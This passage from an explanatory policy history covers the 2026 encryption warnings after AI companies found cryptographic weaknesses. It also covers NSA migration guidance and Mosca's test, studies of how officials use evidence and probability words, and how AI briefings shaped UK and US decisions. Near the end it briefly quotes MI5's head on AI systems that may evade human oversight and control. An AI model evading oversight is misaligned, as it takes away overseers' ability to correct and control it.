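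CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements on the finding soon, and said the key question was whether they would make real systems easier to break. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic became "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run". However, Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its results also strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but lack the repeating pattern that the new attack exploits.

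### Why the agencies still recommend lattices

CIRG advised the whole country to continue moving to lattice-based cryptography, even though Anthropic had published an attack on it that same week. It gave this advice because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. NIST, which sets the standards, assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in the new standards (NIST, 2026).

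The private discoveries, which are separate from the published attack, add a second reason. On 2 December, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

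| | Published finding | Private discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Concerns | Lattice problems behind the new standards | Some cryptography now in use |
| Method | Public | Withheld |
| Outside judgement | CIRG: far from practical | None published |

The agencies' advice is therefore sound, but it would leave most of the world depending on one family of mathematics, as it does now. CIRG wanted NIST to prioritise standards based on other designs, even if they were less efficient. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. But a hybrid is only as secure as the stronger of its schemes, so pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve would add little if the companies turned out to have broken the curve.

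### What the NSA told operators to do

The NSA addressed its guidance to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which are mainly classified and military networks. The first job is to make an inventory of encryption, because many organisations do not know where they use it. It may be in a website, a door lock, a backup tape or a chip that checks software when a machine starts.

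Operators should then assess the risks and deal with the most important systems first. Matishak and Martin report that, under the guidance, operators should find and remove several methods the government has not approved, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. Larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, may serve as a stopgap where operators cannot yet upgrade.

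The NSA was especially worried about equipment that nobody can update. Suppose a hospital buys a scanner in 2027 and plans to use it for 20 years, and a fixed chip inside accepts any software with a valid elliptic-curve signature. If somebody learns to forge those signatures in 2035, the hospital must replace the scanner or spend the remaining 12 years unable to trust its software. The NSA therefore wants buyers to demand post-quantum signatures before they sign a contract. According to Otto, new purchases for national security systems have to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027 anyway.

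The last element of the guidance is cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one method for another quickly. This may prove the most valuable part, since it would still help if somebody found a practical attack on lattice-based methods.

### Why data stolen today matters

The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in order to read it later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a simple test for this danger. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years until the organisation finishes moving to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the old kind. Data is exposed if

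x + y > z

This is because the last record under the old encryption will be sent *y* years from now and must stay secret for another *x* years.

Suppose a health ministry must keep patient records secret for 15 years. If it finishes migrating in 2035, nine years from now, its records are safe only if no one breaks its current encryption within 15 + 9 = 24 years. If it finishes in 2030, four years from now, that period falls to 15 + 4 = 19 years.

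The inequality gives a yes or a no, but a minister would also want to know how much is at stake. That depends on when the break comes:

| Break comes in | Records exposed if migration ends in 2035 | Records exposed if it ends in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Sent from 2021 to 2035 | Sent from 2021 to 2030 |
| 2046 | Sent from 2031 to 2035 | None |
| 2051 | None | None |

In the first row, the ministry fails Mosca's test on either schedule, but the faster one still protects five years of records. No schedule can protect records that thieves copied before the migration. A file stolen in 2026 will be exposed if the break comes before 2041, whatever the ministry does now.

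President Trump's Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, contains both of these end dates. Matishak and Martin report that agencies have until 2035 to finish, but must use post-quantum methods in their most valuable and highest-impact systems by 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures. The extra year for signatures makes sense because an attacker can store encrypted files now and decrypt them later, but can't forge signatures until the cryptography can be broken. Sorting systems by importance is also reasonable, but Mosca's test depends on how long data must stay secret. An obscure archive of personnel files might need protection for 50 years and still have a 2035 deadline.

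The hardest number to estimate is *z*. Until this year most planners estimated it by tracking the progress of quantum computers, which are large, expensive and fairly hard to hide. A mathematical discovery may need no new machine. The private discoveries could have shortened *z* a great deal or hardly at all, and only people who have seen them can judge. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so it is unclear whether the officials who chose 2030 knew about any of them.

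Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details of the weakness, moved the end of their migrations from "several years out" to the first half of 2027. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, gives Google's recommended date as 2029. The two companies' hurry may be a sign that the weakness is serious, but they would have reason to move early even if it were mild, because they are prime targets for foreign spies and have fewer old systems to replace than a government department. Chris Krebs, a former head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, thought they were "absolutely signaling urgency", according to Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026), but he also said that ordinary users did not need to worry.

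### Who knew, and what everyone else had to guess

By their own account, the two companies promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Their statement mentions no other government. At least one infrastructure company, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, also heard early. Its head, Matthew Prince, wrote on the day of the announcement: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this along with Prince's advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) reports that Cloudflare was one of eight technology companies that endorsed the government's call that day.

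The channel served its first purpose. Two rival companies reported a dangerous discovery to the government before criminals were known to be using it, and they restricted access to the details. Both companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, which is a warning that a third laboratory, perhaps in another country, could probably do the same.

Outsiders had to rely on indirect evidence. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, looked at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thought the attack probably ran on ordinary computers, because the NSA had mentioned no major advance in quantum hardware. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such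 curve, P-256, was broken. Valsorda's inference is plausible, but the NSA may have had a more routine reason. As Matishak and Martin point out, none of the methods on the list had ever been approved for national security systems, and the guidance does not describe any of them as broken.

Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. A 256-bit curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps to defeat. If a new method took 2¹¹⁰ steps, cryptographers could call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to defeat it. If the method took 2⁷⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in about 20 minutes. Johnson reports that neither the companies nor the government had made clear whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or defeat the encryption completely.

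Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These experts were right about the public evidence, but the important evidence was secret.

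NIST, which civilian organisations would normally ask, did little to help. Its statement of 3 December promises a faster timetable for retiring the old methods, but it names no affected methods and, as Soghoian notes, does not appear to cover the private discoveries. That left the NSA as the most informative official source, which is awkward because the NSA also breaks other countries' codes. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and had kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information can answer. However, once two companies had found the weaknesses, the agency could no longer count on keeping them to itself.

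The Register reported on 3 December that British officials had confirmed an undisclosed discovery affecting encryption in use and saw "no immediate threat". How they learned of it is not public. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their plans, and recommended a "measured approach" for most others. Governments without contacts in Washington or the AI companies could only study the same press releases as Valsorda.

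There was a good case for withholding the method and even the name of the affected encryption. The name alone would have shown anyone with a strong model what to attack, and no country can replace its encryption in a week. But the companies' statement of 5 December contained three facts that would hardly have helped an attacker: the discoveries had nothing to do with the lattice papers, they left the new standards intact, and they posed no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December, the agencies had released only a weaker version of the third. Releasing all three that day would have prevented much of the confusion.

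Confusion does practical harm because frightened organisations make changes too quickly. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade without the years of planning and testing, with hurried changes taking down important systems. Krebs acknowledged that the warning came at a bad time, with holidays approaching and many companies freezing changes to their systems. A hospital that replaces its encryption over a weekend to guard against an attack that may be decades away could lose access to its patient records for days.

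## Whether briefings change what governments decide

In June 2026, the American government set deadlines for replacing old encryption, about six months before it announced the AI companies' discoveries. An agency that speeds up after a briefing may therefore only be doing what it had already planned. Economists deal with this problem by briefing randomly chosen officials and comparing them with the rest, but their studies concern tax letters and school meals rather than AI.

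### Brazilian mayors and a tax letter

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in Brasília in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute talk about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal staff whether they were sending such letters.

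Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were sending the letters. Attending the talk raised the chance by 10 percentage points, to roughly 42%. Because 38% of invited mayors attended, 100 invitations led to about four more municipalities sending the letters (100 × 0.38 × 0.10 ≈ 4).

About 42% of the mayors at the talk sent letters. Without a comparison group, an observer might have credited the talk with all of them, an estimate more than four times its real effect. Nobody has a comparison group for the briefings of prime ministers on AI.

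Hjort and colleagues admit that the evidence may not explain all of the talk's effect. The talk may just have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, and a recommendation without any studies might have worked as well.

They also ran an experiment on beliefs with 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, and could then see a real study's result by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their guesses towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to large studies, but gave the same weight to studies from rich and poor countries. Ministers may likewise overlook how much a test network differs from a real hospital's.

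### Good news and margins of error

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) looked more closely at how people interpret evidence. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The policymakers were mid-level officials, the kind who write briefings for ministers.

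Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw invented results, some with narrow confidence intervals and some with wide ones, and revised their probabilities. An ideal reader would follow Bayes' rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the weight to give the result. It equals the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the result. A larger variance means more uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise enrolment by 2 points, with a variance of 1, and a study finds 4 points. If the study's variance is also 1, *k* is 1/2 and the official should expect 3 points. If the study's variance is 4, *k* is 1/5 and the official should expect only 2.4 points.

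The participants took too little account of how precise the results were, although this tendency was statistically significant in only some of the tests. The evidence was stronger that they changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Vivalt and Coville calculated that, with both biases, someone who read six typical studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, and would give a 95% range 2.2 points wide when it should be 3.2. The researchers in the sample did not do significantly better than the policymakers, so giving the task to a scientist may not help.

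It is hard to say whether a preference for good news would lead a minister to take AI risk more or less seriously. A reassuring test result is good news for most people, but a minister who has just asked for a larger security budget may prefer an alarming one.

The findings on precision are easier to apply. Participants gave precision more weight when they saw the number of observations than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. An adviser reporting the invented hacking test from the start of this history should therefore say "6 of 20 runs" rather than rely on "15% to 52%". Participants also helped decide how to divide real money between two programmes and further research. Those who saw wide intervals gave 5.7 percentage points more to research, which is a sensible response to weak evidence.

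### Why cities ignored results that worked

An official can believe a finding and still do nothing about it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities, where a behavioural science team had helped departments test new wording for letters and emails. City staff had helped design the trials, and the changes were cheap. Yet the cities adopted the new wording after only 27% of the trials.

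| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New wording did worse than the old approach | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant margin | 25% |
| It did better by a significant margin | 30% |
| The city already sent a similar letter or email | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The city had to start sending one | 12% (6 of 52) |

Cities' decisions depended mainly on whether they already had a letter to change, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Academics and behavioural scientists had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new letters, but the real gap was 55. Because this was a follow-up and not an experiment on officials, the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. However, the gap also appeared when the researchers compared trials within the same city.

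Staff who remembered a trial nearly always recalled its result correctly, so forgetting was not the main problem. When asked what would help most, city employees named priority from decision-makers and ranked stronger evidence near the bottom.

### From local letters to national risks

A reminder letter is cheap, easy to stop and backed by trials in several countries. Delaying a frontier model is expensive, the developer will probably object, and no government can observe what would have happened without the delay. The 10-point effect in Brazil is therefore no guide to how large an effect an AI briefing would have. The effect could be smaller because the decisions are more expensive, or larger because a frightened prime minister pays closer attention than a mayor at a convention.

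The finding about existing letters probably applies better to national governments. A government department also finds it easier to amend a bill than to write one, and to bring forward a deadline than to set a new one. A prime minister can supply the priority that city staff said they lacked, but the department still needs people, money and often a law.

Neither these studies nor the CETaS research on AI-assisted intelligence tested a briefing about AI. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. AISI could send one finding to 200 officials in different departments and ask what they would advise. Half would get a one-line summary, and the other half would get the number of runs and the safeguards and defenders missing from the test. Their answers would show whether they understood the finding, but not what a prime minister would do with it.

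### How readers interpret "likely"

Climate scientists, like AISI, have difficulty describing uncertain dangers to politicians. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, gives each of its probability words an official range of probabilities. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read sentences from an IPCC report, a few of them reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the scientists could have meant, and a best guess. The table shows how many gave a range that lay entirely within the official one.

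| Term | Official meaning | Readers without the official guide | Readers who could open the guide at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict standard, and most ranges overlapped with the official one. But readers tended to interpret the words as closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so strong statements sounded weaker. A later study in 24 countries found the same pattern, and Fordham University reports that the vast majority of its participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

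A separate table of definitions, such as the British Probability Yardstick, is therefore a weak remedy. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which tested 924 people on the American intelligence agencies' scale, notes that readers often ignore such guidelines. The scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" starts at 60% for NATO and 66% for the IPCC, while for British intelligence analysts it runs from 55% to 75%. A minister who reads all three kinds of report has to remember which scale each one uses.

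Even experts disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8%. This is possibly because people call a fairly small chance "likely" when the event is deadly, since even a 10% chance of an avalanche is a serious risk to a skier. AI researchers may well do the same when they talk about catastrophe.

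In their letter to Andy Burnham, AISI's directors used "highly uncertain" and "could", which are on none of these scales. The avalanche researchers did test "possible", and readers' estimates of the probability it meant varied widely. Two ministers could therefore agree with the letter while one took it to mean a 5% chance and the other 60%.

The directors could have avoided this by writing, for example (with invented figures), "we put the chance at about 30% by 2030, and would not be surprised by evidence that moved it to 10% or 60%". Advisers often resist such numbers because they look too precise, but a wide range makes the uncertainty clear. Unlike the volunteers in Illinois, ministers can ask the adviser what a word means, and the experiments suggest that they should ask even when they think they know.

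### What the Covid-19 inquiry found

Between 2020 and 2022, British ministers had more scientific advice on Covid-19 than almost any government has had on AI. Yet Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, summarised the response as "too little, too late" in the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. NEN's *COVID verdict* reports that all four UK governments had clear advice to lock down in March 2020. By then, in Hallett's view, they had already taken too long to grasp the scale of the threat.

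Hallett praised the quality and speed of SAGE's work but found a weakness in how it chose its experts. According to the inquiry's summary, which East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces, SAGE had no systematic way to make sure its expertise was broad enough. It recruited people through existing networks and relied on those who could take time away from their normal jobs.

The inquiry's first report, published in 2024, was harsher about the years before the pandemic. Hallett found that groupthink had often undermined the advice on preparedness, that advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and that ministers heard too narrow a range of opinion and did not challenge it enough. She recommended that governments bring in "red teams", outsiders whose job is to attack the official view. These criticisms cover planning before 2020, not SAGE's meetings during the emergency.

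The advisers disagreed, arguing that SAGE could quickly assemble the right experts for each question and that debate inside the group made its advice as robust as the time and data allowed. They said that nobody had shown the inquiry a convincing alternative, and that some critics had misunderstood SAGE, whose role was to advise, not decide. The last point is fair, because SAGE could not order a lockdown. The defence of its internal debate is less persuasive, because that debate leaves out the objections of any specialist nobody thought to invite.

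The UK government replied to the second report's recommendations in March 2026. Four of them concern scientific advice:

| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of experts from all four nations and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; a better selection process is due in 2026, and open calls are a "longer-term ambition" |
| Publish technical advice and minutes as early as possible, unless there is a good reason not to | SAGE will publish as soon as practicable, but the government of the day will weigh the risks |
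| Give advisers clear terms, including pay when the work takes them away from their jobs | New terms by 2027, with guidance on compensating employers |
| Invite representatives of the devolved governments to SAGE from the start | Their chief scientific advisers will receive invitations, normally as observers |

Two of these would be harder to apply to AI. Recruitment through existing networks is an even greater problem in AI, where so many experts have worked for the same few companies. Open calls could bring in people who know how hospitals or power grids fail, but the government has postponed them. The inquiry also accepted commercial confidentiality as a reason not to publish. That exception could cover most of what AISI knows about an unreleased model, whereas in a pandemic it would cover only a few documents.

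### Before and after the AI briefings

Without a comparison group, the best available test is to compare what a government had planned before a briefing with what it did afterwards, and to consider what else could explain any difference.

| Briefing | Already under way | New afterwards | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company heads in London, May 2023 | A taskforce with £100 million | Access to companies' models; the Bletchley summit; AISI | ChatGPT's rapid growth; public warnings from researchers |
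| Meetings at the White House and in San Francisco, 2023 | Federal work on AI standards and civil rights | Executive Order 14110, with its priority on labelling fakes | Pressure from unions and civil-rights groups |
| Mythos in Britain, spring 2026 | Calls for boards to take cyber security seriously; powers over critical suppliers, dating from 2023 | Joint statement to financial firms; oversight of four cloud companies; a planned stress test | AI tools found many more software flaws |
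| Mythos in Washington, spring 2026 | A ban on Anthropic's products, partly blocked in court | Renewed contact with Anthropic; a June order asking companies for early access | The Pentagon dispute; departures among the White House's AI advisers |
| AISI's letter, November 2026 | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill; £500 million in the Budget; the National Cyber Action Plan; Britain's G20 presidency | AI Cabinet Committee; proposed Manchester Compact; reviews of cyber defences | The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP); a critical report from MPs |
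| Encryption, December 2026 | Deadlines of 2030, 2031 and 2035 | NSA call for faster action; NIST promise of a faster timetable | Anthropic's published attack on lattice problems; fear of quantum computers |

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 Downing Street meeting. Rishi Sunak recalled the heads of AI companies telling him there that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". But his government had announced the taskforce that became AISI a month before the meeting, mainly to help Britain build and use AI models, so the meeting cannot explain its funding. The meeting may help explain why the taskforce turned to testing for dangers, and the government could hardly have got access to the models without talking to the companies.

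Biden made labelling AI-generated content a priority in his 2023 executive order on AI after seeing and hearing fakes himself, which makes this part of the order unusually easy to trace. A decision that closely matches a particular piece of evidence is a better sign of influence than a general promise to take AI seriously.

The Mythos warnings offer a closer comparison, because the Bank of England wrote about AI both before and after them. Six days before Anthropic's announcement it barely mentioned cyber security, and on 15 May it urged firms to fix flaws faster. Some of the difference comes from what ministers had asked the first time, but the six weeks between the two left little time for other causes. The ministers' own open letter to businesses in April was much less of a change, since it repeated earlier calls for company leaders to take responsibility for cyber security, according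 to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

AISI's November letter probably influenced government decisions less than its publicity suggested. De Zoete and Burnikell dated it 29 November, and by the next afternoon Burnham had announced a cabinet committee and called for an international agreement on four principles. Officials seldom prepare so much in a day. The government had introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill a year earlier, and had talked in October about extending it to loss of control. The warning was not new either. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke in October 2025 of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Burnham had also given the AI minister a seat at the cabinet table by September, which he said had "lifted the level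 of the conversation", as AJ Bell reports.

AISI may still have influenced Burnham before it wrote the letter. The Prime Minister's Office attributed his concern to conversations with the institute and company leaders "over recent days", and AISI had been advising ministers for much longer. Its influence is most plausible for the cabinet committee and the Compact, which deal with control of AI. The attack on the DWP better explains the investigation, the review of every department's defences and the promise to consider bringing government services under the bill. Burnham would have had to respond to that attack even if AISI had never written to him.

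Most of the firm measures in the table used something that already existed, such as a funded taskforce, a power from 2023 or a bill before Parliament. This fits what DellaVigna and colleagues found in American cities, though six cases chosen for their prominence cannot prove the pattern. Briefings may also have effects that the table misses, because no new measure results when a briefing persuades a minister not to cancel a programme, or reassures a minister that nothing needs to be done.

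Secrecy can also lead people to misjudge whether a briefing prompted a measure. If Anthropic or OpenAI told officials about the encryption weaknesses before June 2026, the deadlines that seem to predate the warning could have been a response to it.
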